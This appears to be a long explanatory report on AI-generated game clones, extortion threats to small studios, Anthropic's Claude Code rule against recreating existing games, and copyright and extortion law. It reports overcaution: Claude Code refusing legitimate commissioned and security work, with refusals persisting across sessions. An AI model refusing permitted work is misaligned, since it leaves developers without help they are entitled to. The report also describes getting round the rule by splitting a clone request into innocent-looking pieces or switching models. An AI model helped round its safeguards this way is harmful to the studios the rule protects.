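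More modestly, Valve could have an employee compare two pages when a studio complains that the newer one has almost the same title and pictures as its own. If buyers were likely to confuse them, Valve could delay the newer game. The employee wouldn't have to judge who had the idea, and there would be time for the comparison because a page must be public for two weeks before release. This wouldn't help a developer who has no page yet, or stop a clone with a new name and new art, but it would address the harm that Studio Bitdot faces on Steam with little inconvenience to anyone else.

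In Output Lag's translation, Giardino preferred making Steam "a smarter, more dynamic platform" to limiting developers' access to it. In practice, this means leaving the problem to Steam's recommendations, which, according to Wilkinson, depend on how many people buy and play a game. Most bad clones should get little exposure, because hardly anyone wants them. But if a good clone comes out before the original and sells, Steam will show it to more people, because the recommendations don't account for whose idea it was.

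### Two sentences in Claude Code

In late October some game developers found that Claude Code refused to work on their projects. A YouTuber called Chasm then posted what seemed to be the reason, a new instruction that Anthropic's servers had been sending to Claude Code since around 27 October. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reproduced the wording on 30 October. The instruction allows Claude to make original games, including ones in a familiar genre or based on the user's own material, but not to build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name or if the user calls it original.

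The instruction is part of the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's request. Anthropic can change it from its own servers without users installing anything. According to Chasm, the instruction arrived under the internal label "tengu_heron_brook", and users have no setting to turn it off.

Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change the same day in a post on X, which Leong (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*. Osmani wrote that Anthropic had "added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5" because its usage policy prohibits using Claude to infringe intellectual property. Osmani added that original games and genre games were "meant to keep working" and invited people to report cases where Claude had refused to work on something that was theirs.

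The text Chasm posted is also two sentences long, so it is probably complete. Leong describes the instruction as also covering attempts to disguise a copy by altering its metadata. Neither sentence mentions metadata, so Leong is probably paraphrasing loosely.

Many users had no easy way to find out about the rule. Osmani had posted about it on 30 October, and the post was effectively Anthropic's statement, since a company spokesperson referred the trade site Game Developer to it, according to Takahashi (2026), in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*. But Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported on 1 November that Claude Code's list of changes didn't mention the rule, so a developer who met a refusal and checked the list would have found no explanation. Constantin also reported that Anthropic had announced nothing, which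 was out of date by then.

The extortion emails probably weren't the main reason for the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* mentions them as background and suggests that Anthropic wanted to limit a flood of cracked and cloned games. Takahashi thinks Anthropic may want to reduce its exposure to copyright claims. Both explanations fit the timing better than the emails do. The rule came five weeks after the release of Opus 5.5, which had set off the wave of ports and takedown notices. By then, only a handful of people had publicly complained about the emails, and no large publisher with a legal department had done so.

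### Commissioned wargames

The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. On 30 October they complained on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, that Claude Code was refusing this work because of the new rule. They called the rule a "blanket category rule" that didn't distinguish piracy from professional work for a game's owner.

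Anthropic's support bot said the policy applied to all customers without exception, according to the developer's account in Constantin. The bot's answer may not reflect what Anthropic intended, since Osmani was asking people that same day to report wrongful refusals. Anthropic later passed both of the developer's support tickets to staff. The developer filed an appeal and asked for a way to verify professionals.

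It isn't clear that this refusal was wrong. One commenter on GitHub argued that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered port unless the developer was doing it for the rights holders. "Clients who own the games" could mean publishers or people who bought a copy. If the clients are ordinary buyers, Claude was arguably following the two sentences, although a private digital version of a board game somebody has bought does much less harm than a rival product on Steam.

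The developer said in a later update that Claude had kept working on the projects after the rule reportedly arrived. It began to refuse only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected them, and it then kept refusing in new sessions on the same code. A commenter suggested that the project's saved notes or its Git history, the record of changes to the code, now contained the refusal, so Claude read it again at the start of each session. The developer planned to clear the notes and history.

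If this account is right, the rule didn't stop Claude from recreating a specific game until somebody raised the question. Claude may therefore refuse an honest developer who asks for clarification but build the game for a copyist who doesn't ask. One case can't show how often this happens, and Claude might have immediately refused to recreate a different game.

Some other complaints from the same weeks probably had a different cause. Claude Code's safeguards against cyberattacks flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another developer's security review of their own game. Users also told Tom's Hardware that Claude was blocking harmless reverse-engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The game rule doesn't mention security or reverse-engineering, and the site said the timing of the two kinds of restriction might be a coincidence.

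Anthropic revised the rule within about a week. Tom's Hardware reported on 5 November, in *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, that Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre when someone asks for a copy of an existing one. Osmani acknowledged that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". The offer may satisfy someone who asked for "something like *Tetris*", but it is still a refusal for anyone who wants a particular game, presumably including the wargame developer's clients.

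### What Claude can't check

Whether a game is a clone depends largely on facts outside the conversation, such as who drew the pictures, who owns the rights and what the user plans to do with the result. Claude sees only the request and the files, so it has to take the user's word for the rest.

| Person asking | What Claude has to go on | What the rule calls for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A studio remaking its own older game | Files, and the studio's word that it owns them | Help, since the designs are the user's own |
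| A contractor with the owner's permission | A known title, and perhaps a contract Claude can't verify | Unclear, because the rule doesn't mention permission |
| A fan who wants *Super Smash Bros.* | A famous name | Refusal |
| A copyist with pictures of an unreleased game | Unfamiliar pictures that the copyist claims to have drawn | Refusal, if an unreleased game counts as "existing" |

The rule is likely to work best in the fan's case, because *Super Smash Bros.* is in Claude's training data and Claude will recognise it even if the user changes the title. It is likely to work worst in the copyist's case, because an unreleased game by a small studio is unlikely to be in the training data. Claude might find the game's Steam page by searching the web, but a copyist can leave out the title and say that the screenshots are early designs, and Claude would then be unable to tell the copyist from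 the real developer.

The rule offers limited protection to the studios that received extortion emails. Takahashi describes Anthropic as acting against remakes of "popular or upcoming games", but the rule's text mentions only existing ones. Even if Anthropic means it to cover upcoming games, Claude will often not know that it is looking at one.

Another problem with the exception for genres is that the more people copy a game, the easier it becomes to ask for another copy without breaking the rule. Takahashi gives the example of asking Claude Code for a "match-3 game like Candy Crush", a puzzle in which the player lines up three matching pieces. There are so many of these that the request clearly describes a genre. By mid-October, Studio Bitdot's haystack game had at least 14 imitators on Steam, so a copyist could have argued that needle-finding was a genre too.

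A verification scheme like the one the wargame developer asked for would solve part of this problem. A studio could prove that it controls a game's Steam page, for example by placing a code there, and Claude could then work on that game freely. Contractors could ask the owner to do the same. The scheme would cost little and spare honest developers some refusals, but it wouldn't catch a copyist who claims to be making a new game, because Anthropic can't demand proof of ownership for every original game someone starts.

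### Other ways to make a clone

As Osmani described it, the rule applied to one model in one program. Other programming tools that use Opus 5.5 have their own system prompts, which don't have to include the two sentences, although Anthropic's usage policy still applies to their users. People may also get around the rule by asking for a copy in pieces, since each request sounds like ordinary work on an original game. For example, they could ask for a fishing line that the player lowers past the fish, and then for a gun to shoot the fish out of the air.

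Copyists can also switch to another company's model. The rough *Sonic* and *Smash Bros.* remakes in September came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have added a similar rule. Parreno asked, apparently with some irony, whether everyone else would follow Anthropic to avoid lawsuits. They might, since large publishers can sue OpenAI as easily as Anthropic. But a company without such a rule may win customers from one that has it, especially if the stricter company's model keeps refusing legitimate work.

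Even if every large AI company adopted a rule, it wouldn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Their makers can train them to refuse certain requests, but they can't add two sentences to a copy someone has already downloaded.

The rule could still reduce the number of clones. Many of the people who copied Holmér's clip did it on a whim, and a refusal might have stopped some of them. Extortionists are harder to deter, because they can find another model in an hour or bluff without making a clone.

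## What the law says about the clone and about the threat

A studio that gets one of the emails may have two separate legal complaints. The first, if a clone exists, is mostly a matter of copyright, which the studio has to enforce itself, and it is often weaker than developers expect. The second is about the demand for money, which can be a crime even if nobody ever makes a clone. This complaint is stronger, but the police may never find the sender.

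### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. In a game, the rules count as ideas. *How to legally protect your video game from AI clones* (2026), a guide for studios by the law firm Deviant Legal, lists the code, characters, animations, maps, interface and music as expression. It gives the example that anyone may make a game about an Italian plumber, as long as he doesn't look too much like Mario.

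In most countries, copyright begins as soon as someone writes the code or draws the picture, without registration. It also covers unfinished work that is original enough, so releasing a clone first gives a copyist no rights over the studio's game. But a studio can only protect work it owns. Freelancers often keep the rights to their work unless there is a written agreement, so Deviant Legal, which sells help with contracts, advises studios to have one.

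Using AI can also weaken the original game's protection. A US federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Others may therefore be free to copy, in the United States, any of the AI-generated material in Takashi Mochibe's *Dragon's Chronicles* that lacks a human creative contribution. Copyright would still protect his own code and writing.

### *Tetris* and *Mino*

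Desiree Golden founded Xio Interactive to make *Mino*, an iPhone game that was openly a version of *Tetris*. Xio asked for a licence and was refused. It then studied copyright law, took legal advice, and copied everything it considered a rule or a function, but not the original code. Tetris Holding sued, and in *TETRIS HOLDING, LLC et al v. XIO INTERACTIVE* (2012), the federal judge Freda Wolfson ruled against Xio.

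Wolfson treated the basic game as an idea that anyone may use. In that game, pieces made of square blocks fall, the player rotates them to fill horizontal lines, full lines disappear, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Xio could use all of that, but it had also copied the shapes, bright colours and movement of the pieces, and a playing field 10 squares wide and 20 high. She wrote that even if the rules required a tall field, Xio could have made one 8 squares wide and 15 high.

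Xio argued that it could copy anything related to a rule. Wolfson replied that almost everything in a game is related to its rules, so this would leave hardly any protection. She made an exception for cases where there are few or no other ways to express an idea. But Xio's expert had admitted that a designer could make the pieces in an almost unlimited number of ways, and Nintendo's *Dr. Mario* had already used similar rules with pills and viruses.

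The case was easier than most because Xio admitted copying *Tetris* on purpose and disputed few facts. For example, Xio didn't dispute that a piece changes colour when it locks into place, and Wolfson listed this change among the protected features, though she said in a footnote that she couldn't see much of a change in the videos of either game.

*Tetris* also has no counterpart in the real world. In earlier cases about karate and golf games, judges gave little protection to features that any game on the same subject needs, such as golf clubs and sand traps. The same reasoning would probably apply to the hay in the haystack games.

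### *Triple Town* and *Yeti Town*

The other American case of 2012 is closer to what the emails threatened. Spry Fox had made *Triple Town*, a game where players match objects to turn them into better ones, and was negotiating with the publisher 6waves Lolapps over a Facebook version. Pocket Gamer's *6waves settles with Spry Fox in Yeti Town/Triple Town clone debate* reports that Spry Fox's chief executive, David Edery, said 6waves used the negotiations to take ideas from the unfinished game and get a clone, *Yeti Town*, into Apple's App Store before *Triple Town*.

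In September 2012, Judge Richard Jones refused 6waves's request to dismiss Spry Fox's lawsuit. The law professor Eric Goldman called the ruling "illuminating and confusing" in *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons*. Jones treated much of what Spry Fox complained about as free to copy, including the points and coins, the six-by-six grid and the way the in-game shop set its prices. The wording of the instructions had only thin protection, which probably prevents little more than word-for-word copying.

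Although that seemed to favor 6waves, Jones let the case continue because he found the setting and the sequence of objects similar enough. *Yeti Town* had a snowfield instead of a meadow and yetis instead of bears, but Jones thought a snowfield "not so different from a meadow". Schwimmer Legal (2012) accepted his view of stock elements but objected to this comparison. Goldman reports that another professor, Greg Lastowka, thought the ruling moved copyright slightly towards protecting game mechanics.

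The decision was only preliminary. Jones held that Spry Fox had "plausibly identified enough copying" to continue with its claim (quoted in Rose, 2012). The companies settled that October and Spry Fox got ownership of *Yeti Town*, so no court decided whether the game infringed.

### A pool game in England

English judges gave the maker of the original game less protection in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2007). Nova made an arcade pool game called *Pocket Money*. Two rival games also had a cue that rotated around the white ball and a pulsing bar that showed the strength of the shot. The Court of Appeal considered these similarities too general for copyright to protect.

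Nova also argued that the sequence of images in its game was an artistic work separate from each still image, but the court disagreed. An English studio that relies on its copyright in artwork is therefore best off pointing to particular pictures that someone copied, while Wolfson could compare the overall look and movement of two games. The facts partly explain this difference, because pool is a real game and the rivals' versions looked quite different from Nova's.

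### Three ways to copy an invented game

Suppose a studio is making a puzzle game in which the player folds a paper landscape to guide fireflies into jars. The studio has published a trailer and a demo.

One copyist makes a game about folding a sea chart to steer submarines into harbours, with new art and new levels. This is almost certainly legal in both countries. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit pairs the *Tetris* case with *DaVinci v. Ziko*, in which a Texas court in 2016 allowed a card game set in ancient China to reuse the rules of *Bang!*, a card game about the Wild West. The *Triple Town* case leaves a little doubt in the United States, especially if every submarine corresponds to a particular firefly in the studio's game.

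Another copyist has an AI model rebuild the same fireflies, jars and folding hills from the trailer. The clone can infringe even though the two games share no files, as *Tetris* and *Mino* shared none either. An opinion article on GamesIndustry.biz says there is an argument that someone infringes by trying prompts until the output is substantially a copy, and that using AI doesn't "wipe the slate" clean. In the United States this clone would probably infringe. In England the studio would also have a good case if it could match individual pictures. But if the copyist took only the papercraft style and drew different creatures, the studio would probably lose, because copyright doesn't cover a style.

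Copying is hard to prove here because a model might draw glowing fireflies in jars for someone who has never seen the trailer. The prompts could show whether the art was copied, but the studio would probably have to sue to get them.

A third copyist takes code and pictures from the demo, as NoGlyph accused another haystack developer of doing. This is the easiest case to win, since anyone can compare the files. If an AI model renamed the functions and redrew the pictures, the copying might still be illegal, but the best evidence would be gone.

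In the published lines of the email to Mochibe, the sender mentions only a "similar" game made with AI tools, so it isn't clear which kind of clone they meant. Most copies made from a short clip probably fall between the submarines and the rebuilt fireflies.

### Getting a clone taken down

Few small studios can afford a lawsuit, but sending a takedown notice is free. The takedown procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law passed in 1998. Shops that follow the procedure avoid liability for much of what their users upload.

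1. The studio sends the shop a notice that identifies its own work and the infringing page. It states that it believes in good faith that the copying is unauthorised, and declares under penalty of perjury that it has the right to act for the copyright owner.
2. The shop removes the page promptly and tells the clone's maker. The law sets no exact deadline.
3. The maker can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. They must give a name, address and telephone number and accept that a US federal court can hear the case.
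4. The shop forwards the counter-notice to the studio. It puts the clone back 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio tells it that it has sued.

A clone can therefore be back on sale within about three weeks. But an extortionist has good reason not to send a counter-notice, since it requires a name and an address. They could invent both, but that would also mean lying under penalty of perjury.

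Someone who believes their clone is legal is harder to stop. Tetris Holding sent takedown notices in August 2009, and Apple removed Xio's game *Mino*. Xio sent two counter-notices, and Apple said it would restore the game unless Tetris Holding sued. Tetris Holding sued that December, and Judge Wolfson ruled on 30 May 2012, almost three years after the takedown notices.

An American studio normally has to register its copyright before it can sue for infringement, although most foreign works are exempt. The US Copyright Office also offers preregistration for types of unreleased work that are often copied before release, including video games. The fee was $200 in the office's 2020 fee schedule, the same amount the extortionists asked for.

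A takedown notice can get a game removed from a store before its release. TechSpot reports that the unreleased sandbox game *Allumeria* disappeared from Steam after what appeared to be a mistaken notice from an AI bot. This suggests that a studio that finds its own pictures on a clone's "coming soon" page can have the page removed before the clone goes on sale.

Copyists can send takedown notices too. Techdirt reports that Valve removed the horror game *No Players Online* a week after its release, when a "former friend" of the developers claimed to be a co-author. The developers say this person had done nothing for the game, and Valve restored it after they sent a counter-notice. If an extortionist released a clone first and then reported the original, an employee at the store would see that the clone had the earlier release date. The studio could lose most of its first three weeks of sales,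 which matter a great deal to a small game.

American law makes people liable for knowingly sending false takedown notices, but the studio would have to find the sender and sue. It would also struggle to prove its losses, because a game that has never been on sale has no earlier sales for comparison. If the studio registered its copyright only after the copying began, it usually couldn't claim lawyers' fees or the fixed damages that American law offers in place of proven losses.

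Large publishers are in a much better position. By early October, Activision and Bethesda had sent legal notices over AI-made *Modern Warfare 2* and *Fallout* projects (Gach, 2026, *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects*). Later that month, Microsoft and Epic were sending notices in batches, but people were copying games faster than the publishers could respond (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели ИИ — получили ИИ-клоны Minecraft, Call of Duty и Fortnite*).

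A rich company can sue a store that ignores its complaint, but a two-person studio is unlikely to have the money to do so. Ubisoft sued Apple and Google over *Area F2*, which it considered a complete clone of *Rainbow Six: Siege*, and the game promptly disappeared from both companies' stores, according to PocketGamer.biz.

### Names and dated records

Copyright doesn't protect a game's title, but a trademark can. Gamma Law's *2025 Video Game Development Primer* advises studios to search for conflicting names and register titles and logos early. In the United States, a studio can apply before it has sold anything, as long as it genuinely intends to use the name. Registration would help against a clone whose title is the same or similar enough to confuse buyers, but it wouldn't stop a clone with a different name.

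The title also has to be distinctive. *Iron Pilgrim* is a better candidate than *Needle In A Haystack Simulator*, which simply describes the game.

A studio without a registered trademark will find it harder to bring a claim before its game is released. Tetris Holding also won a claim over trade dress, the distinctive appearance by which buyers recognise a product, but it had to show that people already associated that appearance with *Tetris*. English law has a similar claim called passing off, which requires goodwill among customers. Advance publicity can occasionally create enough goodwill, but an unreleased game with few wishlists is unlikely to have it.

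Dated records are useful against a copyist who claims to have made the game first. The best are those dated by someone else, such as a trailer uploaded to YouTube or a build uploaded to Steam. A history of code changes on the developer's own computer is weaker evidence because the developer can alter the dates, but combined with early sketches and emails, it can show the game developing in a way that would be tedious to fake.

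Such records can show what the studio had made by a certain date, but not that the other person copied it. A public trailer or a download of the demo makes it easier to prove that the person had the chance to copy it. The records don't help if the copyist took only the idea.

### When a demand for money is a crime

Demanding money under threat of cloning a game can be a crime even if nobody releases or makes a clone. The email Mochibe received in October, when AI clones of his game were still only a threat, might therefore already have interested the police. These are the main laws that might apply.

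| | US federal law | England and Wales | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Title 18 of the US Code, section 875(d) | Theft Act 1968, section 21 | Penal Code, article 249 |
| What the prosecution must show | A message across state or national borders that threatens to injure property or reputation, sent with intent to extort money or another thing of value | An unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause someone a loss | A threat that frightens someone into handing over property or giving up an economic benefit |
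| If the victim refuses to pay | The crime is still complete | The crime is still complete | The sender can be guilty of an attempt |
| Longest prison sentence | 2 years | 14 years | 10 years |

Scotland, Northern Ireland and American states have their own laws on extortion and blackmail. A more serious US federal law, the Hobbs Act, covers extortion that affects commerce.

Asking for Steam items instead of cash probably makes little legal difference. The items are a "thing of value" under US law, and Japan's law covers economic benefits as well as property. In England, gain and loss have to involve money or other property, but a developer who didn't have $200 worth of items would have to spend money to get them.

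There has to be a demand, so Weasel Pit's own threat on Reddit to clone another developer's game wouldn't count.

Bluffing is no defence, and lying about having a clone to get money can also be fraud in all three countries. If the senders had no clones, as seems likely, a prosecutor might not have to decide whether releasing one would have been legal.

### Threatening to do something legal

If, however, the sender really has made the game about submarines and sea charts, they are free to release it and normally free not to. It seems odd that offering not to release it in exchange for $200 could be a crime.

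English law deals most directly with the threat to clone a game, because the threatened act doesn't have to be unlawful. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), Lord Wright said that menaces include threats of any action "detrimental to or unpleasant to the person addressed". The demand is unwarranted unless the sender believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the threat is a proper way to support it. A freelancer who threatens to sue over an unpaid invoice normally believes both. Someone who has never worked for a studio would struggle to convince a jury that they believed it owed them $200 for not copying its game.

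Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1954, when it said that the threatened harm doesn't have to be illegal. Someone who knows about a crime may lawfully report it to the police, but commits extortion by threatening to report it in order to frighten the criminal into paying for silence. The same reasoning should apply to a threat to release a legal clone, as long as the threat is serious enough to frighten a developer into paying.

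American law is less clear. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), a woman demanded $40 million from the entertainer Bill Cosby, threatening to tell a tabloid that he was her father. Selling such a story can be legal, but the appeals court held that a threat to someone's reputation can still be wrongful if the person making it has no plausible claim to the money, or if the threat has nothing to do with their claim. The people who sent the clone threats had no claim to the money. But they threatened a game's sales more than anyone's reputation, and it isn't obvious that competing for future customers injures a studio's property.

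*Levitt v. Yelp* (2014) would help the senders a little. Business owners accused the review site of manipulating their ratings to make them buy advertising. The appeals court said that threatening economic harm to get someone to pay for a legitimate service isn't extortion, unless that person already had a right to be free of the harm. A studio has no right to be free of legal competition. But Yelp was selling advertising, and the senders don't seem to have been offering any service.

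The answer can also vary between states. One part of California's extortion law covers threats of an "unlawful injury" to a person or their property, so it could matter there whether the clone would infringe copyright. New York's law includes threats to harm someone's business through an act that "would not in itself materially benefit the actor". That fits a clone so bad that its maker would lose the $100 publishing fee, but it may not cover one that would earn money. A prosecutor could still try to use another part of the law.

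In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a reason to treat such demands differently from ordinary trade. Someone who buys bread is better off because the baker exists, but someone who pays a blackmailer for silence would have been just as well off if the blackmailer had never existed. The studio is in the same position as the blackmailer's victim, since its $200 would only remove a problem the sender created. Mochibe offered to buy the clone if it was more fun than his own game, which would have been an ordinary purchase because he would have got a game for his money.

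It's harder to say what should happen to a developer who independently made a similar game, planned to release it anyway, and offers to stop for a fee. Such an offer looks more like a business deal, but competition law may forbid it because companies generally can't pay rivals to stay out of a market. Nothing published about the emails suggests that their senders were in this position.

### Who would investigate

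All three countries can in principle prosecute someone who sends a demand from abroad. The American law covers messages in "foreign commerce", and English courts can try someone who emails a demand from another country to a person in England or Wales. Japan can generally treat a crime as committed in Japan if part of it happens there, such as a developer receiving the threat.

Finding and arresting the sender is harder. Police would need records from the email provider and Valve, and perhaps help from the country where the sender lives. The United States, Britain and Japan belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries share electronic evidence, but many other countries don't. This takes months of work, which is hard to justify for one unpaid $200 demand.

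American developers can report an extortion email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, but it received 86,415 complaints about extortion in 2024, so a single report is unlikely to get its own investigator. In Britain, developers can contact their local police or use Report Fraud, the service that replaced Action Fraud. In Japan, they can go to the prefectural police, who also take reports of cybercrime online. Valve has asked for reports too, though it regards extortion as mainly a police matter.

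A report is still worth ten minutes of a developer's time, because fifty complaints that name the same Steam account would be a much better reason to open a case than one complaint would. The developer should keep the original email, since a screenshot leaves out the full header.

As of 6 December 2026, no police investigation or arrest over the emails was publicly known. None of the three developers is known to have reported the demand to the police.
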